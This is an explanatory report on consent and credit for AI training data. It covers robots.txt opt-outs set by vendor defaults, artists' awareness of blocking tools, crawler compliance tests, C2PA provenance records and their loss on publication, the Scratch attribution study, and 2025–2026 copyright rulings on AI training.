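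Most of the Czech defaults come from one company, Shoptet, which provides software for online shops. Its standard settings allow search engines, opt out of AI training and leave use in AI answers unspecified. Lawenda checked 25 Shoptet shops in Common Crawl's archive and found that 23 had gained the opt-out line between mid-August and mid-September 2026. The Czech opt-out rate therefore probably rose more than fourfold in about a month without thousands of shopkeepers changing their views on AI.

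Owners seldom switch on an opt-out themselves:

| Company | How the opt-out works | Share of its sites that refuse training |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 95% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 60–67% |
| Cloudflare (a ready-made robots.txt) | Off unless the owner switches it on | 0.3–2.1% |
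| Squarespace (website builder) | Off unless the owner switches it on | 0.2% |

If Shoptet had offered a switch instead of setting a default, its customers might have used it at the highest rate seen in any group of Cloudflare customers, about 2%. In that case, only about two of every 60 shops that now refuse training would have done so. The owners of the other 58 might be pleased with the setting, or they might not know it exists. Few seem to have reversed it, since only about 1% of the shops explicitly allow every use, but that may be because owners tend to leave defaults unchanged.

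Lawenda calls a signal like this delegated consent. It's legally unclear whether a default counts as the owner's decision. If courts decide it doesn't, most Czech opt-outs could become invalid.

It is just as hard to tell why a site hasn't opted out. Some owners may want AI assistants to find their products, and others may never have thought about training. Some opt-outs that don't come from vendor defaults aren't deliberate choices either. Lawenda found that software had apparently generated 43% of the robots.txt files that at first looked individually written.

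Large sites opt out much more often than small ones. Sites on a list of the world's most popular domains were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000, 31% opted out. Lawenda recounts that Longpre and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern, with restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to three training datasets, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of sites in those datasets. Well-known sites may have more valuable content, or they may just be more likely to have staff who maintain robots.txt.

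Lawenda's overall rates are probably too low, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely appear on lists drawn from its archive. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.3% of sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list. Including refusals written into sites' terms of use wouldn't add much. In Germany, where about two-thirds of sites link to a terms page, it would increase the number of opt-outs by around 5%. Even with these corrections, the great majority of sites have no opt-out.

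### Artists who want to refuse but don't know how

Artists are a better test of whether not opting out means agreement, because researchers have asked them what they want and also checked their websites. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists who share work online, recruited through artists' social and professional networks. More than 97% wanted some way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of those who hadn't heard of it said they would be likely to use it.

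Of the 38 artists who knew about the file and had a personal website, 27 hadn't used it to restrict AI crawlers, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no control over the file, and five pointed out that they also posted on other platforms, where their own site's settings had no effect.

These artists were generally willing to make an effort. In the whole survey, 83% had already responded to AI-generated art in some way, most of them by using Glaze, a program that subtly alters a picture to make its style harder for AI to copy. Others shared less work or posted it at lower resolution.

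Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 artists' websites listed by two American artists' associations. More than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services, and most of these services didn't let customers edit robots.txt. One, Carbonmade, refused two AI crawlers for every customer. Paid customers of another, Wix, could edit the file, but none had, and the researchers found its interface confusing.

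Squarespace offered a simple switch, which 49 of 293 artists (17%) had turned on. That rate is far below the 75% who said they would be likely to use robots.txt, although different people answered the survey, and many Squarespace customers may never have noticed the switch. The 17% rate is also roughly 90 times the rate Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in general. The two studies covered different countries and years, but a gap this large suggests that artists care much more about AI training than the average website owner does. A low opt-out rate across the whole web can therefore hide strong objections among the people whose work developers want.

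### Do crawlers obey?

Most artists who were new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it. They were too pessimistic about the biggest companies, at least in 2024 and early 2025. Liu and colleagues set up two test websites, one with a robots.txt file that barred all crawlers and another with a file that barred AI crawlers by name, and recorded visits for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited on their own. Seven obeyed the file, including training crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ByteDance's crawler read the file and ignored it. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without checking the file, though it obeyed in a separate test.

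Smaller operators were much worse at checking robots.txt. The researchers tested 23 third-party crawlers that fetch pages for apps inside ChatGPT, and 20 never checked the file. These crawlers collect pages to answer users' questions, not to train models, so they don't show how smaller developers gather training data. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, which found that bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and that some falsely identified themselves as crawlers with more access.

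Owners can also set their servers to block crawlers, which doesn't require the cooperation of the company running them. About 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked Anthropic's crawlers this way in October 2024. But Google uses the same crawler for search and AI training, so a site that blocks it may disappear from search results. To refuse only the training, the owner has to disallow "Google-Extended" in robots.txt and trust Google to comply.

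An opt-out can come too late, even if crawlers follow it. An illustrator who opts out today can't remove a drawing from a model that has already been trained on it, or from every dataset that already lists it.

### Who has to make the effort?

Attribution norms put the duty on the person who reuses a work. If the stranger reposts the lighthouse drawing without a name, the stranger has broken the norm, even if the illustrator never finds out. Under an opt-out rule, the illustrator has to act first, and a developer who finds no objection has done nothing wrong:

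| | Attribution norm | Opt-out rule | Opt-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | The person reposting | The maker or the website | The developer |
| What if nobody does anything? | The repost breaks the norm | Training may go ahead | Training may not go ahead |
| What must the illustrator do? | Nothing in advance | Set an opt-out wherever the drawing appears | Answer requests |
| What about copies on other sites? | Each reposter owes credit | Each site sets its own signal | The developer has to trace the illustrator |

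In communities that enforce credit, members share the work of finding copies. On Threadless, for example, designers rarely had to find them alone. The nearest equivalent under an opt-out rule is a company like Carbonmade opting out for customers who would never have edited the file themselves. But fans who defend an artist usually know what the artist would want, while a hosting company has to guess what thousands of customers want.

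Reposted copies are the hardest problem for an opt-out rule. An illustrator can block every AI crawler from a portfolio site, but if a stranger reposts the work on a message board, the board may still let those crawlers fetch the copy. A developer who checks the board's robots.txt will find no objection and could reasonably think it has followed the rules, even though the illustrator, the only person entitled to object, has already done so on the portfolio site.

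If the message board blocked AI crawlers, it would create the opposite mismatch by keeping out work by members who would be happy to contribute. In the Kneschke case, the appeal court treated the stock agency's objection as the photographer's own because the agency was acting under a licence from him. A message board usually has no agreement with the maker of a reposted picture, so it would be hard to treat its settings as the maker's decision.

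Hutiri and colleagues argue that nobody can opt out every copy of a work or keep up with every new AI system. A registry like the one Creative Commons proposes could help if it listed works instead of websites. Developers would then have to recognise a drawing even after someone had cropped it, renamed the file and removed the signature. The registry would also have to check who owned each work, or a stranger could register the drawing as their own.

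### The case for opt-out

At one minute per picture, finding the owners of the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B and asking their permission would take 97.5 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 54,000 people. Software could send the messages, but the dataset doesn't record who made the pictures. Many owners would never reply, and an opt-in rule would exclude their work even if they had no objection.

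In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) defends opt-outs on economic grounds. If every owner has a veto, a useful collection may never come together, even when most owners would agree to share, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. An opt-out avoids much of this problem while leaving owners some control, and copyright can still protect them if a model produces a close copy of their work. Biga adds that European developers have already invested based on the current rules and could move elsewhere if the rules became much stricter.

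Biga estimates that by 2035 an opt-out rule would add €942 billion more to the EU's economy than an opt-in rule would. An exception with no right to refuse would add €1.2 trillion. Meta paid for the research, which assumes that an opt-in rule would slow AI development substantially. But when the UK government considered similar reforms in its March 2026 report, it found limited evidence about how copyright affects AI development and couldn't tell how much investment a change in the law would attract.

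The argument about effort also depends on how many people object. Suppose there are 100 million owners and 10% object to training. Under an opt-out rule, 10 million people have to act to get what they want, compared with 90 million under an opt-in rule. If 70% object, the numbers are 70 million and 30 million, and opt-in is easier for owners as a group. Surveys of writers and artists suggest that most of them object, but those surveys are a poor guide to the views of someone who runs an online garden shop. An opt-out rule may therefore suit most web pages but not most illustrations.

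Biga accepts that an opt-out works only if it is easy to automate and there is little doubt about which objections are valid. Europe doesn't meet these conditions yet, and neither owners nor developers can be sure which opt-out formats are binding.

### Permission with conditions

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony's AI research division want developers to treat works as off limits unless their owners agree. They also think a single yes or no to training is too crude. An owner who says yes may be agreeing to every future use of a model, and refusing rules out uses they might have welcomed. A song can also have several singers, a writer and a producer, all with different wishes.

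Their alternative adds a second check when someone uses the model. It would work roughly like this:

1. Owners record the conditions under which people may generate something from their work, such as for teaching but not advertising.
2. A user asks for a song in a particular musician's style and explains what it is for.
3. An AI agent compares the request with the musician's conditions.
4. The system generates the song only if the conditions allow it.

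This is closer to how fans ask permission than a blanket opt-in or an opt-out is, because the musician can consider a particular project. It might suit the writers who told Gero and colleagues that their answer depended on who would use the model and why, though one of those writers expected users to lie.

The check also works better for famous artists than for obscure ones. A user who wants a well-known musician's style will probably name the musician. Someone who asks for "a cosy lighthouse at dusk" names nobody, so the system would have no reason to look up an illustrator's conditions, even if that illustrator's drawing had helped train the model. The illustrator would still need a say at the training stage. Hutiri and colleagues keep that choice in their plan, but it brings back the problem of finding and asking millions of owners.

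### Britain drops its preferred option

After its consultation, the UK government said in its March 2026 report that it no longer preferred an opt-out rule. Creative workers had objected that AI systems would learn from their work without payment and then compete with them, and that opting out would be impractical. Some AI developers and researchers had objected that the plan was stricter than the rules in other countries. The government also cited the lack of evidence and the speed of change in AI. It didn't adopt any of the other options, and technology secretary Liz Kendall said that it "no longer has a preferred option", as Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports.

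Companies therefore still need a licence to copy protected works in the UK for commercial AI training, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026). In principle, this gives British illustrators the opt-in rule that many creators want. But the government's report notes that developers often train models in countries with the most flexible copyright laws, where a British illustrator may have no right to be asked.

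The government promised a review of how creators can control their work online. In August 2026, responding to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, it said the review would look at best practice for disclosing training data. The review had not appeared by 13 October, when the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to a minister asking when it would be published. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject and noted that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take.

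In October 2026, Australia was considering an opt-out plan similar to the one Britain had dropped, according to a leak described in IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). Under such a plan, the Australian authors who told Liang and colleagues that they would refuse to allow AI training on their work, even for money, would each have to find out how to opt out.

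## Can provenance standards carry credit and consent?

A provenance standard is a shared technical format for recording where a file came from and how it has changed. The record can include an illustrator's name and a statement that they don't consent to AI training. Unlike a website's opt-out, a record inside a picture file can stay with the picture when someone copies it to another site. But very few pictures on news sites have a signed record like this, and the record doesn't prevent a developer from training on the picture.

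### How a Content Credential works

The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded in 2021. It calls its records Content Credentials. Suppose the illustrator exports the lighthouse drawing from an art program that follows version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, released in early 2026. The program would:

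1. Write a series of statements about the drawing, such as which software the illustrator used, what edits they made and, if they wish, their name.
2. Calculate a hash of the picture, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed the picture.
3. List the statements and the hash in a "claim", and sign it with a secret digital key.
4. Store everything in the image file.

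Anyone with the right software can later check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone has altered the drawing or the statements, the check fails. A program that edits the drawing can add its own record and keep the old one, so the file builds up a history. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that this history can have gaps, because people may change a picture without updating its record.

A valid record shows that the signer made certain statements about the picture, not that they are true. According to Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication*, how much people should trust the content depends on how much they trust the signer, which is often a software company or camera maker rather than the artist. If the stranger opened the lighthouse drawing in the same art program and exported it, the new file could have a valid record with the stranger's name in it.

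An earlier date on the illustrator's record might show who had the drawing first. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) found that attackers can replace these timestamps without detection, and that some checking tools accept signatures from keys known to be compromised. For now, a signed record is useful evidence in a dispute about authorship but shouldn't decide it alone.

### A "do not train" statement

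Earlier versions of the standard had labels for allowing or refusing data mining and AI training. In a March email, Adobe's Rosenthol (2024) explained that these statements had moved to a separate group concerned with identity, authorship and ownership. That group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), now maintains the replacement labels, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*.

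The change still causes confusion. When an EU consultation referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions", meaning statements about text and data mining, C2PA (2026) clarified that its specification contains no standard assertion of this kind and that the subject is outside its scope. Other groups can add their own, so a Content Credential can carry a refusal, but only as an extension that another body maintains.

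The CAWG statement lets the signer mark training as allowed, not allowed or subject to conditions. A crawler can still download the drawing, and a developer can train on it without opening the record. The refusal has an effect only if the developer's software checks for it and the developer chooses to obey it or is legally required to.

The illustrator could also use a simpler, unsigned field for data-mining preferences, which the PLUS Coalition developed with IPTC, the photo metadata group. IPTC says image creators want their terms to stay with the picture. The field is easy to fill in, but someone else can just as easily delete it or change a refusal to a permission.

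### What survives publication

Websites often resize or compress an uploaded picture, which creates a new file. The site may leave the record out of the new file, or keep it even though the hash no longer matches. Either way, the check can no longer confirm where the picture came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove Content Credentials, and concludes that a credential is evidence when present but that nothing can be inferred from a missing one.

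The best recent figures come from news sites. For IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a program visits several hundred publishers each month and examines the main picture from up to 20 recent articles on each site. The results below come from different monthly runs, so small gaps between them mean little:

| What IPTC measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Pictures with any standard photo metadata | 9.9% |
| Pictures with a creator's name in the file | 7.1% |
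| Pictures with a Content Credential | 0.54% |
| Publishers using the unsigned data-mining field on at least one picture | 2.6% |
| Publishers using the signed CAWG statement on at least one picture | 0.2% |
| Publishers whose robots.txt bars OpenAI's training crawler | 38% |

The 0.2% is a single publisher, which IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* identifies as IPTC itself. Many publishers refuse AI training for their whole site, as IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* shows, but almost none attach the refusal to their pictures.

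Most of the few signed records weren't about photographers either. In the July run, described in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), 15 of 6,845 pictures had a signed record. OpenAI had signed six, presumably to mark AI-generated images, and four came from IPTC's own site. Someone had altered one of the 15 after signing, and another had an expired certificate.

C2PA's account of adoption is more encouraging. It reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026. These claims are compatible with IPTC's results, because an organisation's pictures can lose their credentials before they reach a reader.

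It is difficult to tell from a finished page whether a picture lost its metadata or never had any, as IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) acknowledges. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* nevertheless says that publishers and content-delivery networks discard details that photographers "almost certainly embedded". The test also sets a low bar for credit, since a creator field that contains only "AP" counts as much as a photographer's name.

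There is little sign of overall progress. IPTC found that 8% of news pictures carried a credit or copyright notice in 2018 and 7.7% did in September 2026, although the two surveys chose pictures differently. Individual publishers changed much more. Between 2019 and 2026, the *Washington Post* fell from 31% to zero while *USA Today* rose from 0% to 95%, so publishers can evidently keep the information if they want to.

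At an IPTC conference in April 2026, media organisations described old tools that delete metadata when they import a file. Kaptur (2026) summed up their view as "The cryptography works; the plumbing does not." The timestamp problems suggest that the claim about cryptography is optimistic.

### Finding a lost record

The C2PA specification includes two ways to recover a record after a website has removed it. The art program can add an invisible watermark to the picture that points to a copy of the record in an online repository. Alternatively, software can calculate a fingerprint, a code based on what the picture looks like, and search the repository for a match. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint is meant to stay similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture.

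The Microsoft report favours watermarks that lead to a signed record. It considers fingerprints useful to human investigators, but too unreliable for high-confidence public checks and expensive at scale. Fingerprints do have one big advantage for the lighthouse drawing, because the illustrator can register one years after the stranger copied the picture. A watermark helps only if the illustrator added it before the copying.

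Some registries aim to link fingerprints to owners. Melcher System's *Securing the Visual Record* describes how a company called Liccium connects a standard type of fingerprint to signed statements about rights. Other registries, such as the Do Not Train Registry, collect refusals in one place. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, think registries like this could reduce creators' work, but that creators would probably still have to act together to make companies comply.

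A fingerprint match still couldn't show who owns the drawing, and some matches would be wrong. If software wrongly matched one picture in 100,000, a search of the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B would produce 58,500 false matches. A developer could leave those pictures out of a training dataset with little loss, but a scheme that used the matches to pay creators would pay many of the wrong people.

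### How owners marked pictures in CommonPool

Pictures already in training datasets mostly depend on older ways of marking ownership. Lee and colleagues searched for copyright notices in 4.8 million downloadable pictures with English captions from the smallest version of CommonPool, checking the metadata, the captions and the pictures themselves. They found a notice in at least one of these places for 2.56% of the pictures, mostly in the metadata (2.27%). That suggests about 122 million pictures with notices in the full dataset.

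At most 747 of the 123,096 pictures with a notice had one in more than one place, so a developer who checked only the captions would miss most of the notices in the metadata, and vice versa.

Watermarks were much more common. Lee and colleagues checked 955 random pictures by hand and found watermarks on 106, so they estimate that 9% to 13% of the whole dataset has them. A watermark is part of the picture, so it stays when a website deletes the metadata, but software is bad at recognising it. In a separate sample from LAION-5B, the dataset's own watermark scores missed about half of the watermarked pictures, and about two-thirds of the pictures they flagged had no watermark.

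Lee and colleagues also read the terms of use of the 50 domains that supplied the most pictures, which account for about 45% of the sample. Of the pictures from these domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping. Most of the terms didn't mention AI, and many came from hosting companies, so the 60% is a poor estimate of the share of picture owners who object to training.

The notices are ambiguous too. "© 2019" beside a name is a claim of ownership and doesn't show what the owner thinks about AI, and a picture without a notice can have just as much copyright protection. Lee and colleagues want a single opt-in system for expressing consent to AI training. In the meantime, they recommend that dataset curators publish the address of the page where each picture appeared, so that developers can at least look up its terms. Rules in robots.txt offer little protection when developers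 download the pictures listed in a dataset, because the download program doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler by default.

### When software gives the credit

Even if every record survived and AI systems displayed the names in them, creators might not feel credited. The best evidence comes from Monroy-Hernández and colleagues' study of the remixing site Scratch, where most users were between 8 and 17, with a median age of 12. Soon after the site opened in 2007, some users complained that others were taking credit for their projects, and a 16-year-old suggested that the site add creators' names automatically. The administrators then added a line under every remix with a link to the original project and its creator.

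The researchers examined 932 remixes that the original creators had seen, and classified any comments they had left. After the change, slightly more creators stayed silent, and slightly fewer left positive or negative comments. These differences could be due to chance, since differences at least this large would appear about 27% of the time if the new line had no effect (p = 0.27).

Credit from the remixer was linked to a clearer difference. In 276 of the 932 cases, the remixer had named the original creator in the project's description:

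| Original creator's reaction | Remixer gave no credit | Remixer gave credit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive comment | 16% | 31% |
| Negative comment | 16% | 14% |
| Neutral comment | About 6% | About 6% |
| No comment | 62% | 49% |

Positive comments were about twice as common when the remixer gave credit, though negative ones were only slightly rarer. Of the 388 creators who commented, 61% were positive when the remixer gave credit and 42% when the remixer didn't. The automatic line didn't replace written credit. Remixers gave written credit in 31% of cases before the change and 27% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. One creator demanded credit from a remixer even though the site already displayed the creator's name.

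To find out why, the researchers showed fictional remixes to 12 young people, nine of whom used Scratch. Most preferred written credit because it took some effort and showed that the remixer cared. A nine-year-old dismissed the automatic line because "it always says that". A ten-year-old liked written credit because the remixer could add a thank-you. Several still wanted both, since people forget to give credit and the automatic link made the original easy to find. Two suggested that administrators could settle disputes by writing the credit into the remixer's notes, which would make it look as if the remixer had given it.

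The researchers conclude that computers can attribute but that crediting "takes a human". The before-and-after comparison is fairly weak support for this. Scratch had only just opened, so its users and customs were probably changing quickly. The data cover almost 24 weeks, from 15 May to 28 October 2007, although the paper gives the period as twelve weeks. Many of the children would have started and finished their summer holidays in that time. The new line may also have changed the remixes themselves, because a child who knows that the site will name the source has less reason to post an exact copy. Adding the line to a random half of the remixes would have given a more reliable answer.

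The result for written credit has a different weakness, because children who thank others may also make better remixes or be friends with the original creator. The researchers adjusted for the creator's age and gender and the complexity of the original project, but not for friendship or the quality of the remix, and they call their results tentative. It is also unclear how well the preferences of 12-year-olds apply to illustrators who need work, who might prefer an automatic link with thousands of viewers over a kind note from one person.

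An AI system that lists its sources is much closer to Scratch's automatic attribution line than to a thank-you from a remixer. The list may not make creators feel better about the use of their work, but it could help people find the original. It could also help people give credit themselves, because someone who publishes an AI-generated picture can thank an illustrator only if they know whose work was involved.

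### Naming the sources of an AI output

An AI system could name the documents it looked up, the datasets its developer used for training, or the training items that most influenced a particular output. Wührl and colleagues examine what is feasible for systems that generate text:

| What the system names | What a creator learns | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved source | The system looked up the work for this answer | Already in use |
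| A training dataset | The developer trained on the collection | Easy if the developer cooperates |
| The most influential training items | How much the work affected this output | Not yet practical for the largest models |

Some AI systems search for relevant documents, add them to the model's input and link to them in the answer. The answer may misrepresent a source, and readers who are satisfied with the answer may never visit the original. A group representing 99% of the Danish news industry has accepted this kind of attribution in a deal with ProRata, which advertises that it shares half its revenue with publishers. The publishers control which articles ProRata can use. However, links to retrieved documents don't identify the works the underlying model was trained on.

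The easiest option would be for developers to publish a list of their training data. If they don't, creators have to investigate for themselves, for example by asking a model to complete a passage from their work. A correct completion suggests that the model memorised the passage, but a failed one doesn't prove that the developer left the work out of the training data. A list of datasets would also do little for an illustrator, because a list that includes LAION-5B doesn't identify the people whose pictures are in it.

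The most direct way to measure the lighthouse drawing's influence is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the outputs. Doing this for every picture in LAION-5B would require training billions of models. If the dataset contains both the illustrator's drawing and the stranger's copy, the comparison could also wrongly suggest that neither had any influence, because removing one leaves the other in the dataset.

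A method called the Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging a work's contribution over every possible combination of the other works. But an exact calculation for 20 datasets would require more than a million training runs, one for each of the 2²⁰ combinations. Researchers have developed approximations that don't require retraining and have tried them on smaller language models, but Wührl and colleagues note doubts about how well the approximations perform and what they measure.

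Developers could instead search the training data for works that resemble the output. This takes less computation and is easier to understand, but a resemblance doesn't prove the model relied on the work. The works with the most influence may also look unrelated to the output. Wührl and colleagues know of only one proposed system that shows users matching training passages alongside the generated text, and it finds only word-for-word matches.

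One proposal is to list the oldest first when many works match, so that nobody can gain credit by making copies. That would be fair to the illustrator only if the system had the original drawing and a reliable date for it. If the dataset contained only the stranger's copy, the stranger could get the credit.

Wührl and colleagues imagine a writing assistant that alerts users when a suggestion closely resembles something distinctive in an author's work. The author would receive a tiny payment when the alert appeared and a larger one if the user chose to use the idea and acknowledge the source. This would combine automatic attribution with the user's decision to give credit, but it depends on search methods that don't exist yet.

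### Which demands can a record meet?

A provenance record works best for giving credit when someone displays a whole picture. If the stranger's message board kept the record and showed the name in it, readers would learn who drew the lighthouse even if the stranger didn't tell them. Creators who don't want credit could leave their name out, since C2PA encourages software makers to give them that choice. A record is much less useful for crediting the training data behind an AI-generated picture, because the developer would still have to work out which records were relevant to that picture.

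A provenance record can help a developer find the person to pay. But in IPTC's July run, only 1.2% of news pictures included a link to someone who could license them. A collective scheme may not need such detailed records, because a developer could pay one fee for a whole collection, as Wührl and colleagues point out. The scheme would still need a fair way to divide the money.

Consent is harder to record than credit, because a record of who made a drawing only identifies whom to ask. A signed statement that allows training comes closer to consent, but it means little if the signer doesn't own the drawing. An art program could also add the statement by default, as some website companies do with opt-outs, and the illustrator might never notice.

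The effect of losing a record depends on the default rule. Under an opt-out rule, if a website deletes the illustrator's refusal, developers are free to treat the drawing as available. Under an opt-in rule, a developer who finds no record has no permission, so deleting records would shrink the supply of training data and give developers a good reason to press websites to keep the records.

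## When is data collection without individual consent legitimate?

Collecting data can be lawful without being legitimate. It is lawful if courts would allow it, and legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even if they would have preferred a different rule. People who lose a fair vote, for instance, usually have reason to accept the result. A developer with a strong legal defence could train on the lighthouse drawing after the illustrator had asked it not to. An archivist who saves a website that is about to shut down might infringe copyright without giving anyone much reason to complain.

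### What courts had allowed by late 2026

In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use, though both rulings had limits. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup accepted the training but not Anthropic's library of pirated books, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the claims over how it got the books. AP (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

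In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta had used the books for a very different purpose, so the 13 authors who sued had to win decisively on harm to their market. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the record contained no evidence of such harm. Authors with better evidence might win a similar case. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (June 2026) reported that the authors had asked Chhabria for permission to appeal.

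The first American appeal court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS, a start-up, had built a legal search engine. Its contractors took headnotes, editors' short summaries of legal points, from Thomson Reuters's research service Westlaw and turned them into practice questions for the system. In September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that copying 2,243 headnotes in this way was not fair use, because ROSS hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

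ROSS never showed the headnotes to its users, and it pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1% of them. But it could have written its own questions from about ten million free judicial opinions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court's answer: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

It is unclear how far this ruling reaches. ROSS's system only found passages in existing opinions and wrote nothing new, so a court could treat a chatbot or an image generator differently. Lawyers expect to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Some authors dislike the result, which Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls a disservice to fair use.

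Creators who sue over missing names have struggled. In September 2026, another appeals court refused to expand the federal ban on removing copyright information. Mullin (2026) welcomed the result on behalf of internet users and programmers in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. A California judge also dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed such information from art used for training, though the artist may try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. American law therefore does little to enforce credit in AI training, even though online communities enforce credit more consistently than any other demand.

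German courts disagree about AI training, and the EU's highest court has yet to rule on generative AI. Advocate General Szpunar, the adviser in its first such case, treats training and answering questions separately. He thinks a chatbot that retrieves news articles to answer a user can infringe the publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He also warns that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

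The American judges asked how a developer got its copies, what it used them for and whether it would take the owner's customers. The answers also matter for legitimacy. But a developer needs a fair-use defence only when the owner hasn't agreed, so winning on fair use can't show that anyone consented.

### Should the law follow public expectations?

Lawmakers have a practical reason to care what people think is fair. In *Copyright Noncompliance* (1997), copyright scholar Jessica Litman argued that people ignore copyright rules they don't believe in. In *The Utility of Desert* (1997), law professor Paul Robinson and psychologist John Darley similarly argued that people obey criminal law largely because they see it as a reliable guide to right and wrong, and that it loses this authority when it punishes conduct they think is harmless or excuses conduct they think is wrong.

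Applied to AI, the argument is that if most people think developers should ask or pay, a law that requires neither will seem unfair, and people will respect copyright less in general. For example, someone caught downloading a film could point to a company that legally copied a million books.

The argument is weaker for AI training than for downloading, because the people who must obey a rule about training mostly work for companies with lawyers, and fines can make a company comply even with a rule it considers absurd. But developers also depend on people continuing to publish, and people can't be fined for choosing not to. Fans have locked their stories, artists have altered their pictures to confuse AI, and Wührl and colleagues expect creators to contribute less without a meaningful incentive to take part. A law that creators find unfair may therefore leave developers with less new material,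 even if everyone obeys it.

Public opinion can also rest on mistakes. For example, a law based on the answers to Rousse's survey about open licences would punish some copying that the owner had allowed. Robinson and Darley's argument works best for wrongs such as theft and assault, on which people mostly agree. AI training is newer and harder to understand, and many people have no firm view of it.

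Better information wouldn't remove conflicts of interest. Creators developed most of the norms about reuse, so those norms reflect little of what readers, teachers or people who want to use image generators need. Threadless members, for example, object to copied ideas as well as copied designs. If the law enforced that norm, the first person to draw a visual pun on a butterfly could stop everyone else from drawing one. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, partly so that people outside the Threadless community can use them.

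Public expectations are a good reason to make developers justify what they do, but not to turn poll results into law. A developer could justify collecting people's work on four grounds: the creators agreed, a group acting for them agreed, the public benefits, or the creators get a share of the returns.

### Individual consent

Attribution norms give some support to requiring individual consent, because both fans and Threadless designers expect others to ask before some kinds of reuse. But these norms depend on there being one known person to ask. They don't cover a developer that needs millions of pictures by people it can't identify, or a friend in the background of someone else's photo.

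Companies often point to a platform's terms as consent. Suppose the illustrator joined an art site in 2015 and ticked a box that allowed "sharing data with third parties". Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, list the four things that European privacy law requires of consent, and the illustrator's tick does badly on most of them:

| Consent must be | Does the 2015 tick qualify for AI training? |
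|---|---|
| Freely given | Doubtful, if the only alternative was not to use the site |
| Specific | No, because "third parties" could mean almost anyone |
| Informed | No, because nobody could have described today's image generators |
| Unambiguous | Only partly, because the tick was deliberate but didn't mention training |

The collection could still be lawful, because a contract clause can be a valid copyright licence and privacy law lets companies use some personal data without consent. But having ticked the box gives the illustrator little reason to accept the training. A site would have much better evidence of consent if it asked people today, in a separate question, about AI training and let them refuse without losing their accounts.

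Even that question would reach only the site's users, not the people who made the pictures they repost. Kyi and colleagues add that a platform may hold pictures from people who have since deleted their accounts, and pictures of people who never had one.

### Terms that AI companies set for others

Critics accuse AI companies of inconsistency. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models, yet AI companies have trained on web pages whose terms prohibit scraping. Critics argue that if anyone may learn from what they can read, a rival should be allowed to learn from a chatbot's outputs.

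The companies' best reply is that their customers accept a contract before getting any output, whereas crawling a public page usually doesn't require accepting one. This difference matters legally because purely machine-made output generally has no copyright protection in the United States. But it reflects bargaining position more than fairness. An AI company can require an account and a contract to use its product, while illustrators who need clients to find them have to leave their portfolios open.

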